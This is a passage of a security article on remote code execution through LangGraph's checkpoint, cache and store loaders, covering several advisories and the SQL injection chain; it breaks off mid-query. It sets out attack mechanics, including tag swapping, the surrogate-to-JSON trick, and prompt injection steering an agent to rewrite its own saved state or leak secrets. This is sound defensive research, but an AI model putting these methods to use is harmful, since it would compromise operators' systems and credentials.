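# Code execution through saved state in LLM agent frameworks: checkpointers, caches and stores

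## What agent frameworks save, and why loading it can run code

An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly calls a large language model and, between calls, runs tools for it, such as web searches, database queries, e-mails and shell commands. Agent frameworks are software libraries that supply the code these programs have in common. One of the most popular is LangGraph, an open-source framework from the company LangChain. It has more than 50 million downloads a month, according to *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a study by the security company Check Point. In LangGraph, developers describe an agent as a graph. The nodes are steps, such as calling the model or running a tool, and the edges determine the order in which they run.

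An agent runs inside a program, the *agent process*, which keeps the agent's state in memory. This state includes the conversation so far, the results of tools and the next step. Because memory is lost when the process stops, frameworks save the state as bytes in a *backend*, which may be a database, a file system or a cache server. To restore the state, code called the *loader* turns the bytes back into program objects. Some loaders do this by calling functions named in the bytes, so anyone who can change those bytes in the backend may be able to choose which functions the agent process calls.

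### Why agents save their state

The simplest reason to save state is to recover from a crash. LangGraph runs a graph in *super-steps*. In each one, all the nodes due at that moment run, possibly in parallel, and LangGraph then saves a snapshot of the state, called a *checkpoint*. If a node fails, the run can restart from the last successful step. The worked example in LangChain's *Checkpointers* runs two nodes in sequence and saves four checkpoints: an empty one, one holding the user's input, and one after each node. LangGraph also saves each node's output as soon as that node finishes, so if one of several parallel nodes fails, those that finished need not run again.

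Checkpoints also let an agent stop while it waits for a person, for example to approve a refund it has drafted. The reviewer may take minutes or days to answer, and keeping a process alive until then would be wasteful. The reviewer looks at the saved state and perhaps edits it, and then a process loads the checkpoint and carries on. Because old checkpoints stay in the backend, a developer can also replay the run from an earlier step, or branch off with a changed state. LangChain calls this time travel. Only the nodes after the chosen checkpoint run again, including any model calls they make.

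Microsoft's Agent Framework also saves a checkpoint at the end of every superstep, and Microsoft gives auditing and moving a workflow between environments as further reasons to do so. Moving a workflow matters for security because the process that reads a checkpoint is often not the one that wrote it, and may run on a different machine. The reading process has only the bytes in the backend to work from.

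### Checkpointer, cache and store

LangGraph divides saved state among three components. The *checkpointer* writes and reads checkpoints and groups them by *thread*, which in a chat application usually means one conversation. LangChain offers checkpointers that store data in the process's memory, in SQLite (a database in a single local file), in the database server Postgres, or in Microsoft's cloud database Cosmos DB. The in-memory version loses everything when the process restarts, so LangChain recommends it only for experiments.

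A *cache* holds the results of earlier steps to avoid repeating slow or expensive work, as LangChain's *How to cache expensive nodes* explains. LangGraph computes a key from a node's input. If the same input comes up again, it returns the saved result and skips the node. According to LangChain's *CachePolicy*, the default key is a hash of the input after it has been converted with pickle, Python's built-in object format. This use of pickle is harmless because it only writes pickle data and never loads any. An entry never expires unless the developer sets a lifetime for it, in seconds. Caching is off unless the developer supplies both a place to keep results and a policy for which nodes to cache, according to a forum member's reply to ketiko in *Does the cache param do anything when using create_agent?*.

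The third component, the *store*, is long-term memory that lasts beyond any one conversation. LangChain's *Persistence* lists user preferences, facts and shared knowledge as typical contents. Each item in a store has a namespace (often a user's ID), a key, a value and two timestamps. The sample value in LangChain's *Stores* is a dictionary with one entry, which records that the user likes pizza.

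A checkpoint holds far more than that, because it has to contain everything the agent needs to resume in the middle of a task.

### One conversation turn, written and read back

Suppose a user writes "Hi, my name is Bob." The application passes the message to the graph together with a thread ID, say `thread-1`. LangGraph runs a super-step and hands the resulting state to the checkpointer's `put` method. `put` in turn calls the serializer, the component that converts objects to bytes, and gets back a pair: the bytes and a *type tag*, a short label such as `msgpack` or `json` that records which format the bytes are in. Then it inserts one row into a table. In the SQLite checkpointer the row has these fields:

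| Field | What it holds |
| --- | --- |
| `thread_id` | The conversation, here `thread-1` |
| `checkpoint_ns` | The graph or subgraph the checkpoint belongs to; empty for the main graph |
| `checkpoint_id` | An identifier that sorts by age, the newest last |
| `parent_checkpoint_id` | The checkpoint before this one |
| `type` | The type tag |
| `checkpoint` | The serialized state, as bytes |
| `metadata` | Notes about the checkpoint, such as the step number and whether it came from user input |

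The bytes in the `checkpoint` field contain a timestamp and the current value of every *channel*, LangGraph's word for one named part of the state, such as the list of messages. They also contain counters that record which version of each channel each node has already processed. A second table stores the outputs of individual nodes, again with a type tag beside each value. The developer chooses whether LangGraph writes this data before the next step starts, while it runs, or only when the whole run ends.

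The next morning Bob asks, "What is my name?" The original process may have exited by then. The application calls the graph with `thread-1` again, and the checkpointer's `get_tuple` method fetches that thread's row with the highest checkpoint ID. It passes the type tag and the bytes to the loader, which uses the tag to select a decoding method and rebuilds the state. LangGraph adds the new question to the old messages, and the model receives all of them, so the agent can answer "Bob".

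A single read can call the loader several times. In the reference implementation that LangChain publishes for people writing their own checkpointers, `get_tuple` calls the loader once for every saved node output, once for the checkpoint and once for the metadata. DeltaChannel, a newer option still in beta, saves only the changes from step to step, so LangGraph has to read back through older rows to reconstruct a value, which can pass bytes written many turns ago through the loader.

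The table has no column for a signature or for who wrote a row. The loader receives a tag and some bytes, so it cannot distinguish a row that an intruder inserted from any other. Microsoft makes the assumption behind this design explicit for its own framework, saying that checkpoint storage is a trust boundary and that developers must never load checkpoints that someone may have tampered with.

### Formats that carry data and formats that name code

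*Serialization* turns objects in a program's memory into bytes that can be stored on disk or sent over a network. *Deserialization* turns those bytes back into objects, and how much can go wrong depends on the format.

Suppose the agent's state includes a delivery date, 5 December 2026. In Python this is an object of the class `date`, from the module `datetime`. JSON, a text format, can express text, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists and dictionaries, but not dates. A developer who saves the state as JSON therefore writes the date as the text `2026-12-05`, and the application's own code has to turn that text back into a date after reading it. JSON is a *data-only* format in the sense that an attacker who edits the file can put in a wrong date, or invalid data that makes the application fail, but cannot make the JSON parser call a function of the attacker's choosing.

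With an *object-rebuilding* format, the developer doesn't have to write the conversion. In simplified form, the saved record contains the module `datetime`, the name `date`, and the arguments 2026, 12 and 5. The loader imports the module, looks up the name in it and calls what it finds with the arguments. Calling a class in Python creates an object of that class, so the result is a real date object.

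Those three steps are not specific to dates. Python's standard library also has a function that passes a line of text to the operating system's command shell. If a record in the same format names that function and gives a command as its argument, a loader without restrictions will import, look up and call it too.

Pickle works this way by design. To save an object, Python calls its `__reduce__` method, which normally returns instructions for rebuilding it: something to call, the arguments to call it with, and up to four optional items for filling in the object's contents. According to Python's *pickle*, these instructions refer to classes and functions by their full names and include none of their code. Developers can therefore fix a bug in a class and still load objects they saved before the fix. It also means that attackers can use functions already installed on the machine by naming them,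 without supplying a program of their own.

A pickle is a list of instructions for a small interpreter. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* identifies two relevant instructions, one that fetches a function by module and name and one that calls it with arguments. An attacker can write these instructions by hand, without starting from a Python object. By default, the interpreter imports any class or function named in the data. The Python developers advise, "Only unpickle data you trust."

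Inspecting the result doesn't help, because the function has already run by the time the loader returns. MITRE's *CWE-502* gives the example of login code that unpickles a token from a network request and then checks the token's signature, which is too late even if the check is sound. CWE-502, "deserialization of untrusted data", is the entry for this weakness in a public catalogue of types of software flaw, and MITRE marks it as often prevalent in AI and machine-learning technology. A CVE number identifies one disclosed vulnerability in particular software, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) links many CVE numbers to a CWE class and a severity score.

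The safety of some formats can depend on how an application extends them. Msgpack is a compact binary format that by itself carries only data, and *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* lists it beside JSON among the secure alternatives to pickle. But msgpack also lets an application define its own types. When the decoder meets one, it calls a function supplied by the application, known as the *extension hook*. If the hook takes a name from the data and calls whatever has that name, the safety of the bare format offers little protection. LangGraph's default serializer has such a hook, and in LangChain's *langgraph-checkpoint 4.3.2* (2026), released on 14 November, it still allows any Python type by default.

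The values in LangChain's store are plain dictionaries, which developers of custom stores can save with ordinary JSON functions. Agent state is harder to save as JSON because it contains dates, message objects, classes the developer wrote and sometimes whole tables of data. Someone has to write a conversion for each of these types or use a format that handles them. LangChain offers pickle as an optional fallback for objects that msgpack cannot handle, such as tables from the data-analysis library Pandas. Microsoft's file and Cosmos DB storage use pickle for dates, data classes and custom objects, with a filter that by default allows only a set of standard types and the framework's own types.

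### What an agent process holds

*Arbitrary code execution* means that the attacker chooses the instructions and the agent process runs them with its own permissions. The harm depends on what the process can access, and agents tend to have access to a lot. A process that calls a commercial model needs an API key, which the attacker could use at the owner's expense. One that saves checkpoints to Postgres has a connection string, often with a password in it. Microsoft's sample code for Cosmos DB creates an Azure credential object in the same process that later loads the checkpoints. An agent that can send mail or change customer records through its tools also has working connections to those systems.

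Code running inside the agent's process may also be able to read the key that protects the saved state. LangGraph can encrypt checkpoints, and the easiest way to set this up is to put the key in an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Code in the process can read that variable and decrypt any checkpoint that uses the same key and that the process can fetch.

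Demonstrations of this attack usually run a shell command, but an attacker could do something less noticeable. *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* describes how a pickle can replace a function in the running program, for example by swapping a password check for one that also uploads the password. In an agent, an obvious target would be the function that sends messages to the model.

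LangChain's advisory on CVE-2026-28277, a flaw in how LangGraph loads checkpoints, describes the damage in similar terms. According to the text reproduced in Miggo's *CVE-2026-28277*, the flaw can let an attacker who can write to the checkpoint store run code in the application, and so expose environment variables or cloud credentials. LangChain plays down the risk somewhat, arguing that in most deployments an attacker with that access has already caused a serious incident, and saying it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. For a later LangGraph flaw that also requires write access to the checkpoint store, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* adds that code execution may give access to other systems the process can reach.

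Even arbitrary code is limited by the environment it runs in. The attacker's code runs under the agent process's operating-system account, inside the same container if there is one, and behind the same firewall. An attacker can do much less with a process that has a single narrow credential and no internet access than with one that has administrator rights to a company's cloud account.

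## How LangGraph's checkpoint loader turns bytes into function calls

LangGraph's checkpointers for SQLite and Postgres share a default serializer, the Python class `JsonPlusSerializer`. Its `dumps_typed` method produces the type tag and bytes for each row, and `loads_typed` is the loader. Despite its name, the serializer writes most state as msgpack, but it can still read the older JSON format. LangGraph gives the parser for each format a helper function that can import Python code and call it. Between November 2025 and May 2026, LangChain published three advisories about these helpers.

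### The type tag selects the branch

The pseudocode below, simplified from the code Porat published, shows the tags the loader accepts and what it does for each. Words in capitals stand for values from the saved row, and everything else is part of the program.

```
load(TYPE_TAG, SAVED_BYTES):
    if TYPE_TAG is "null":        return None
    if TYPE_TAG is "bytes":       return SAVED_BYTES
    if TYPE_TAG is "bytearray":   return an editable copy of SAVED_BYTES
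    if TYPE_TAG is "json":        return parse_json(SAVED_BYTES, hook = json_hook)
    if TYPE_TAG is "msgpack":     return parse_msgpack(SAVED_BYTES, hook = msgpack_hook)
    if TYPE_TAG is "pickle" and pickle_fallback is on:
                                  return unpickle(SAVED_BYTES)
    otherwise:                    raise an error
```

The first three branches are harmless, since they return either nothing or the bytes themselves. The other three can build objects.

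The loader needs the tag because the bytes alone don't reliably identify their format. But LangGraph stores the tag in the same row as the bytes, so anyone who can change the row controls both. An attacker can label a malicious JSON record `json`, even if LangGraph would have saved that state as msgpack. LangGraph has stopped writing a dangerous format, but this gives little protection if the loader still reads it.

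Pickle is the only branch that a row cannot trigger by itself. The application must also enable `pickle_fallback` when it creates the serializer. This argument is off by default, according to LangChain's *JsonPlusSerializer*, though OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) records that it was on by default in caches until version 4.0.0. When it is on, a row tagged `pickle` goes straight to Python's unpickler.

The loader can also run when an application requests a thread's history, even if no agent resumes a run. LangGraph gets the history by calling the checkpointer's `list` method, which, in the code that Porat examined, passes the tag and bytes of every returned row to the loader. Displaying old checkpoints on an administrator's screen could therefore be enough to run code from one of them.

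### The JSON branch: a dictionary that names a constructor

Python's JSON parser accepts an optional function called an `object_hook`. The parser calls it on every dictionary it decodes and replaces the dictionary with the result. LangGraph uses this hook to rebuild saved Python objects, which it stores as dictionaries with a special marker.

LangChain described the marker in its advisory on CVE-2025-64439, an earlier flaw in this branch, which OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* reproduces. (RCE stands for remote code execution.) A marked dictionary has an entry `lc` with the value 2 and an entry `type` with the value `constructor`. The entry `id` holds a list of names that leads to a class, first the module and then the class itself. Further entries hold the arguments. In its original form, the hook worked roughly like this:

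```
json_hook(DICTIONARY):
    if DICTIONARY has the constructor marker:
        module = import_module(MODULE named in "id")
        target = look_up(module, NAME given last in "id")
        return target(ARGUMENTS)
    otherwise:
        return langchain_core_reviver(DICTIONARY)
```

For example, a price of 19.99 might be saved as a `Decimal`, Python's class for exact decimal numbers. The dictionary contains the module name `decimal`, the class name `Decimal`, and the text "19.99" as the argument. The hook calls `Decimal("19.99")` to put the price back in the agent's state.

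The original hook didn't check that the name belonged to a class, or that the application had saved anything of that class, so it would also call an operating-system function with a command as its argument. LangChain's advisory includes a working demonstration. One call to the graph saves a dictionary containing the function's name and the command, and the next call loads the dictionary, runs the command and leaves a file on the disk.

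The marker is also weak because it consists of ordinary dictionary entries. In JSON, a dictionary that a user supplied can look identical to one that LangGraph wrote to represent an object. In CVE-2025-64439, this allowed data submitted through the application to reach the constructor call, so an attacker didn't need direct access to the database.

Dictionaries without the marker go to a second function, the `Reviver` in langchain-core, the library that defines LangChain's message classes. It rebuilds LangChain's own objects and can instantiate only classes on an allowlist, according to LangChain's *Reviver*. LangGraph began specifying that list explicitly in version 4.1.0 of the checkpoint library, according to NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph checkpoint==4.1.0*.

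### The msgpack branch: import, look up, call

Msgpack stores a value of an application-defined type as an *extension*, which is a small integer code and a block of bytes. LangGraph reads msgpack with ormsgpack, a library written in Rust. For each extension, ormsgpack passes the code and bytes to LangGraph's extension hook and puts the hook's return value into the state.

LangChain's *jsonplus* lists eight extension codes. Three call a constructor, passing it a single argument, several positional arguments, or named arguments. A fourth calls a method with one argument. Two are for models from versions 1 and 2 of Pydantic, a data validation library. The last two are for arrays from the numerical library NumPy and for the snapshots that LangGraph's DeltaChannel saves.

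The single-argument code is the simplest. Before the fix for CVE-2026-28277, the hook handled it roughly as follows, again with saved values in capitals:

```
msgpack_hook(CODE, INNER_BYTES):
    if CODE means "constructor with one argument":
        MODULE, NAME, ARGUMENT = parse_msgpack(INNER_BYTES, hook = msgpack_hook)
        module = import_module(MODULE)
        target = look_up(module, NAME)
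        return target(ARGUMENT)
    (similar steps for the other codes)
    if any step fails: return None
```

If the saved value is a price of 19.99, the inner bytes decode to three values: `decimal`, `Decimal` and "19.99". An attacker who can write the row can replace all three. As with pickle, the danger is that the saved data determines which module Python imports, which part of it the hook calls and what argument that call receives, while the program sets only the order of the steps.

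The hook parses the inner bytes using itself as the hook. This recursion is necessary because objects can contain other objects, such as a set of dates. It also allows an argument to be another extension, whose call runs before the outer one. A filter that checked only the outermost type would miss these nested calls.

If an exception occurs at any step, the hook hides it by returning an empty value, and the loader continues with the rest of the checkpoint. This may keep an application working when a single value is damaged, but a malicious call can also take effect, then cause an error and leave little trace except an empty value in the agent's state.

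Msgpack has one advantage over the JSON format. Its binary marking for an extension differs from those for text and dictionaries, so if a user types something resembling an extension into a chat, it is saved only as text. An attacker normally has to control the saved bytes to use the msgpack branch.

### CVE-2026-28277: the msgpack hook

Porat reported the msgpack flaw to LangChain on 19 November 2025, together with two flaws that let attackers inject their own commands into database queries. LangChain first fixed the query flaw in the SQLite checkpointer, on 10 December, which broke the route Porat had found from a web request to the msgpack hook. It fixed the hook on 5 March 2026. LangChain credits Porat's account as the first to report the msgpack flaw, and Porat mentions that other researchers found it independently.

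*Vulnerability Report*, an independent account posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, presents the flaw as a way around the fix for CVE-2025-64439. That fix added an allowlist to the JSON branch, but the msgpack hook didn't use it. The report identifies extension codes 0, 1 and 2 as unchecked and includes output from a test on version 3.0.1 in which a shell command ran. The script printed in full calls the author's own copy of the hook, so it proves nothing about LangGraph, and the output comes from another script that the report doesn't include. But Porat's reading of LangGraph's own code supports the same conclusion.

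In the advisory reproduced in GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), LangChain says the flaw matters under three conditions: the application uses a persistent checkpointer, it loads checkpoints, and an attacker could gain privileged write access to them. Normal use of a checkpointer meets the first two, so an attack depends on the third. LangChain adds that an outsider without a login generally can't reach the flaw if the deployment is correctly configured.

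In November, Porat told LangChain of a practical way to exploit the flaw through the SQLite query flaw. Yet LangChain also wrote in March that it knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. That statement is easier to defend for applications that had installed the December fix than for those that hadn't.

The March release added a check between reading the name and making the call. The hook now compares each type with a built-in set of safe ones, including dates, decimal numbers, sets and file paths, and with any types the developer has registered. In the optional strict mode, it rejects all other types. By default, it logs a warning but still rebuilds the object, so an attacker's function still runs.

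So the fix lets developers close the branch, but it stays open by default. LangChain warns on its reference page that someone who can write directly to the checkpoint database may be able to trigger code execution, and it kept the permissive default in version 4.3.2. An administrator who sees "fixed in 4.0.1" in a vulnerability scanner could easily conclude that upgrading is enough to close the branch.

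The warning is of limited use for detecting attacks, because ordinary applications trigger it too, and a warning about a malicious type could get lost among the rest. In *How to register type in langgraph*, the forum user sog reported a warning that `QuestionRecord`, a class from sog's own project, "will be blocked in a future version". To silence it, sog set an environment variable that, as another user pointed out, doesn't exist. In *[Feature Request] Wire allowed_msgpack_modules in langgraph.json*, a developer working on an integration for the automation company UiPath reported that users saw such warnings every time they resumed a run.

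Old checkpoints loaded without loss under the new default, which is presumably why LangChain chose it. But when a developer supplies an explicit list of classes, objects of any class missing from it come back as plain dictionaries, as the UiPath developer found. The dictionaries keep the data, but code that expects the original object may fail.

### CVE-2026-48775: the JSON hook again

The other 2026 flaw was in the JSON branch, which LangChain had restricted the year before. A researcher at the security company CyStack, with the username pucagit, reported it. LangChain published its advisory on GitHub on 22 May 2026, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-48775*. MITRE's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the CVE number the same day and published the record on 16 June.

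The advisory, which OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) reproduces, is vague about the mechanism. LangChain writes that the loader could rebuild objects "beyond what the application expects", and that this could lead to code execution when it loads a checkpoint. As with the msgpack flaw, the attack requires a persistent checkpointer, an application that loads from it, and an attacker with write access. LangChain adds that the SQLite and Postgres checkpointers use the affected serializer by default, so an application can generally be affected without its developers turning anything on.

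According to LangChain, since version 4.1.1 the JSON branch can rebuild an object only by calling the class's default constructor with the arguments in the saved data. LangChain doesn't name the feature it removed, but this description suggests that the data could previously specify another way to build the object. An allowlist of classes offers less protection in that case, because approving a class for one purpose doesn't make all of its methods safe to call with arguments from an attacker.

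The removed feature had a legitimate use, which was to restore some old objects after their class had changed. Suppose an application saved a Pydantic `Order` object with an amount, and the developer later added currency as a required field. When the loader passes the old data to the new class, the default constructor fails because the currency is missing. Older versions of LangGraph could then fall back on a second method that fills in the fields without checking them, and the application got an `Order` with no currency. Without that fallback, the data passes to the langchain-core reviver, and the application gets a plain dictionary containing the amount.

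This affects few people. LangChain says the problem is limited to checkpoints from before October 2025 that contain Pydantic models and relied on the fallback because the class had changed incompatibly. Old objects still load as before if the default constructor can rebuild them. New checkpoints don't use the feature, because LangGraph stopped depending on it when it moved to msgpack. For months, the loader kept a risky feature that only old data needed, and anyone with write access could create new data that used it.

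### Three fixes, one branch at a time

The fixes are in the `langgraph-checkpoint` library, whose version numbers are separate from those of the main `langgraph` library. The table shows what the two branches did by default after each change.

| Version of `langgraph-checkpoint` | JSON branch | Msgpack branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 3.0.0 | Called any constructor or function named in a marked dictionary | Called any constructor or function named in an extension |
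| 3.0.0 (advisory November 2025) | Allowlist, empty by default | Unchanged |
| 4.0.1 (March 2026) | Unchanged | Allowlist available; by default, a warning and then the call |
| 4.1.1 (advisory May 2026) | Default constructors only | Unchanged |
| 4.3.2 (November 2026) | Restriction from 4.1.1 | Still any type by default |

Version 3.0.0 made the largest change to the JSON branch. NewReleases' *github langchain-ai/langgraph checkpoint==3.0.0* lists it in one line as a restriction on loading the `json` type. According to Miggo's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5*, LangChain removed the older `loads` method, stopped the serializer from falling back to JSON when msgpack couldn't encode some text, and added the allowlist. The `json` branch of `loads_typed` stayed so that the loader could still read JSON already in the database.

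The msgpack flaw remained because LangGraph had the same dangerous operation in two separate pieces of code. The JSON and msgpack hooks each imported a module, looked up a name and called the result, but the new check applied only to the JSON hook. *Vulnerability Report* recommended calling that check from the msgpack hook too. The March fix added a check there, but with a much more permissive default.

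Compatibility probably explains the difference. LangGraph had largely stopped writing JSON, so an empty allowlist affected mainly old data. It uses msgpack for current state, including developers' own classes, so an empty allowlist there could change what almost any agent gets back when it resumes. Even version 3.0.0 caused trouble for some users. In *JsonPlusSerializer does not serialize exceptions*, one reported having to rewrite classes after the upgrade and being unable to do the same for the exceptions that the application also saved. LangChain therefore put the strictest default on JSON, the format applications needed least, and an attacker with write access can use msgpack instead.

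Someone checking an installation needs to look at both `langgraph-checkpoint`, which contains the serializer, and `langgraph`, which contains the code that builds graphs. The two libraries have separate version numbers. For the msgpack flaw, LangChain's advisory lists `langgraph` 1.0.10 as the fixed version, while Porat's timeline gives `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.1. For the later JSON flaw, Lutra Security's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026) lists `langgraph` before 1.2.2 and `langgraph-checkpoint` before 4.1.1 as affected.

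### Can the JSON branch run code?

In an article of 11 June 2026, Porat reviews the formats that the loader accepts and dismisses JSON in one sentence, writing that its hook "does not lead to code execution" and referring to earlier research called LangGrinch. LangChain's advisory, however, warns that the JSON branch could lead to code execution.

LangChain's own advisory had been on GitHub for 20 days when Porat's article came out. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) dates its entry 25 June because that is when the flaw was added to GitLab's database. The difference between the article and the advisory is therefore more likely to come from the versions each refers to than from a discovery made after Porat wrote.

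Porat's statement is wrong for versions before 3.0.0, because the demonstration for CVE-2025-64439 runs a shell command through this branch. Although Porat doesn't say which version the statement refers to, the article seems to describe version 3.0.0 or later, but before 4.0.1. Porat reported the msgpack flaw two weeks after LangChain published the advisory for 3.0.0, and the msgpack hook in the article lacks the check that LangChain added in March.

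In those versions, whether a marked dictionary can trigger a dangerous call depends on the serializer's `allowed_json_modules` option, which accepts a list of permitted classes or the value `True`. The default is `None`, and Miggo describes the resulting allowlist as empty. A marked dictionary that names an operating-system function should then fail to call it, which fits Porat's statement. Such a call could become possible if a developer sets the option to `True` or permits a class with a dangerous method. The restriction in 4.1.1 makes most sense as protection against dangerous methods on permitted classes.

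That doesn't fully settle the matter, because LangChain includes applications with the default serializer among those that may be affected. LangChain may mean only that the vulnerable code is in the class everyone uses, or pucagit may have found a way past the empty list. LangChain has published no example that would show which explanation is right, and says it knows of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments. The evidence for code execution through JSON is therefore conclusive for versions before 3.0.0 but thin for the default settings from 3.0.0 to 4.1.0.

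With default settings the dispute has little practical effect, since an attacker who can write a row tagged `json` can tag it `msgpack` instead, and the msgpack branch still calls any function named in the data. The dispute matters more to developers who have turned on strict mode for msgpack. In versions 4.0.1 to 4.1.0, strict mode left the json branch with the feature that LangChain later removed, so these developers have reason to upgrade to 4.1.1 even without a public exploit.

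## How an attacker's data reaches the loader

LangGraph's loader is dangerous only when it receives bytes an attacker chose. An attacker can write those bytes directly to the backend, get the application to save them, or alter a database query so that its result includes a row the database doesn't contain. The access needed ranges from a database password to control over one field in a web request.

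### Writing to the backend directly

The most obvious way for an attacker to get data to the loader is to log in to the database. A Postgres checkpointer connects with a user name and password, and anyone else who has them can change rows with an ordinary database client. The password may leak through a code repository, a log or a backup, or the database may accept connections from the internet with a weak password or none. SQLite has no server or password, so access depends on the permissions of a single file. LangChain's advisory on CVE-2026-48775, which OSV reproduces, also lists remote stores and shared file systems among the backends at risk.

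The attacker then needs the loader to read the altered row. The checkpointer normally fetches the newest checkpoint in a thread, so the attacker can overwrite that one or add a row whose ID sorts after it. The checkpointer loads the malicious bytes only when someone continues the conversation or views its history. An attacker with an account in the application can trigger this themselves by altering a row in their own thread and then sending a message there.

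LangChain has exposed files in which developers keep passwords. *LangDrained*, by Tokarev (2026) of the data security company Cyera, describes a flaw in the functions that load prompt templates from files, CVE-2026-34070. A template could specify another file to include, and LangChain would read it from any path. The functions accepted only JSON, YAML and text files, but many programs keep access tokens and settings in those formats. In one of the paper's examples, a shared template makes a server read its own Docker login file. A template could also have made it read a settings file containing the checkpoint database's password. LangChain fixed the flaw in March 2026, in version 1.2.22 of langchain-core.

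In the same month, Tokarev writes, a group called TeamPCP hid a program that collects credentials in LiteLLM, a package that many AI applications use. Attackers could plausibly reach the loader by using stolen credentials to alter checkpoints directly, but Tokarev reports no case of this, and LangChain says it has no evidence of attacks on its loader.

An agent can also reach the backend with its own tools. For example, its file-writing tool may have access to the folder that holds the SQLite checkpoint file, or its database tool may log in with the checkpointer's account. Someone who can influence the model, perhaps through instructions hidden in a web page it reads, might then get the agent to change its own saved state. This is a configuration error, because the tools don't need that access to do their jobs, and the developer can remove it without changing the framework.

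### CVE-2025-64439: the application saves a user's dictionary

An attacker doesn't need access to the backend if the application saves the attacker's data there. Chat applications save text from strangers, which is normally harmless because the loader returns it as text. But in versions of `langgraph-checkpoint` before 3.0.0, an invalid character in the text could change how LangGraph interpreted the data saved with it.

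LangGraph normally saves state as msgpack, which distinguishes a user's dictionary from a saved object. But msgpack text has to be valid Unicode, and a Python string can contain an unpaired *surrogate*, which is invalid. Surrogates are numbers that Unicode reserves for one of its encodings, which uses them in pairs to represent a single character. When a string with an unpaired surrogate made the msgpack encoder fail, the old serializer saved the state as JSON instead.

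LangChain's demonstration, which OSV reproduces, uses a state with two fields, one for text and one for a dictionary. The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The caller submits a dictionary containing the entries that LangGraph uses to mark a saved object. LangGraph saves it as msgpack, in which it is only data.
2. A node returns text containing a lone surrogate. The SQLite checkpointer serializes the whole state together, so the next checkpoint contains both the text and the dictionary. Msgpack encoding fails, and the serializer writes JSON with the type tag `json`.
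3. The caller makes another request in the same thread. The loader reads the newest checkpoint, finds the marker in the dictionary and calls the function it names.

LangGraph itself wrote both checkpoints, so limiting who can log in to the database would not have stopped the attack. Signing each row would not have helped either, because the application would have signed the malicious row too.

In the demonstration, the surrogate comes from the node's own code. In a real application it could come from the user, since Python's JSON parser accepts a lone surrogate written as an escape code in a web request. The dictionary is harder to supply because a chat message remains text even if it looks like JSON. The application has to accept structured data, such as a form or a list of preferences, and keep it in the state as a dictionary. A model's tool arguments are often dictionaries too, which might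 help an attacker who can influence the model, but LangChain doesn't discuss that case.

LangChain's advisory also includes a shorter test, which passes only the dictionary to the serializer and is supposed to run the command on loading. The test data contains no invalid surrogate character, so by LangChain's explanation the serializer should choose msgpack and return a harmless dictionary. A developer who turns this example into a regression test needs to add a surrogate, or the test may pass on a vulnerable version.

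Tenable's *CVE-2025-64439* (2025) lists a severity of 9.8 under version 3 of the CVSS scoring system and 7.4 under version 4. The version 3 score is for an attacker who needs no account, while the version 4 score is for one who needs an ordinary account and a deployment that meets particular conditions. Which score applies depends on whether the application accepts structured data from people who haven't logged in.

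Version 3.0.0 removed the fallback to JSON, so new user data could no longer reach the JSON branch that way. It also added an allowlist to that branch, which matters for applications that were already running, because an attacker could have planted a dictionary before the upgrade and triggered it afterwards. LangChain published its advisory on 5 November 2025 and told users of its `langgraph-api` server that version 0.5 and later were safe.

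### LangGrinch: the same confusion in LangChain's core library

Seven weeks later, LangChain disclosed a similar flaw in langchain-core, which saves objects with its own functions rather than LangGraph's checkpoint serializer. The OSV record, *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), is dated 23 December and lists a severity of 9.3. Porat, who reported the flaw, calls it LangGrinch.

The functions `dumps` and `dumpd` turn LangChain objects into JSON text or plain dictionaries, and `loads` and `load` turn them back. langchain-core marks these objects with a dictionary entry `lc` set to 1, whereas LangGraph sets it to 2. If a user's dictionary already contained the entry with the value 1, the writing functions left it unchanged, and the loading functions then treated the dictionary as a LangChain object. The error went unnoticed for two and a half years. In an account published by the security company Cyata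 (2025), Porat explains that the code that writes data was missing a step, which is easy to overlook when auditing the code that loads it.

An attacker could supply the dictionary through the model. Model replies in LangChain carry extra fields, such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, whose contents a malicious prompt can influence. Some streaming features convert these fields to the saved format and back while the application runs, so the attack doesn't require a checkpoint or a database. LangChain's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), lists 12 affected uses, including two streaming methods, message history, and caches from the langchain-community package.

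The clearest effect was the theft of secrets. A marked dictionary could name an environment variable, and by default the loader replaced the dictionary with that variable's value. If the application showed the result to the attacker, they could read the secret. Porat also found a way to obtain secrets without seeing any output, using `ChatBedrockConverse`, a class for Amazon's model service. Creating an object of this class sends a web request to an address given in its arguments, and the attacker could put the secret in one of the request's headers. LangChain's advisory lists only `langchain_core`, `langchain` and `langchain_community` as packages whose classes the loader would instantiate. `ChatBedrockConverse` belongs to `langchain_aws`, so that list seems incomplete.

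Code execution is less certain. One permitted class, `PromptTemplate`, can hold a Jinja2 template, which can run Python code when it is filled in. Cyata reports no way to trigger this by loading alone, so the application would have to use the malicious template afterwards. But the attacker may not need the template if one of the variables stolen through LangGrinch is the connection string for the checkpoint database. If the attacker can reach that database over the network, the string gives them the write access that the checkpoint attack requires.

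LangChain fixed the flaw in langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The writing functions now wrap any user dictionary that contains an `lc` key, so the loader can tell it from a real object. LangChain also turned off environment variable lookup by default, blocked Jinja2 templates and narrowed the list of classes the loader may instantiate. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

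### The Check Point chain: a row that exists only in the result

Programs query most relational databases in a text language called SQL. A well-written program sends users' values separately from the query, as *parameters*, which the database never treats as commands. If the program instead pastes a user's text into the query, the user may be able to add commands. This vulnerability is called *SQL injection*.

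LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer lets an application search checkpoints by their metadata. To find Alice's checkpoints, for example, it passes a filter with the key `user_id` and the value `alice`. Before version 3.0.1 of `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite`, the checkpointer sent the value as a parameter but pasted the key into the query. Simplified, with capitals for the part that came from the filter, the query looked like this:

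```
select  thread, namespace, ID, parent, type tag, saved bytes, metadata
from    checkpoints
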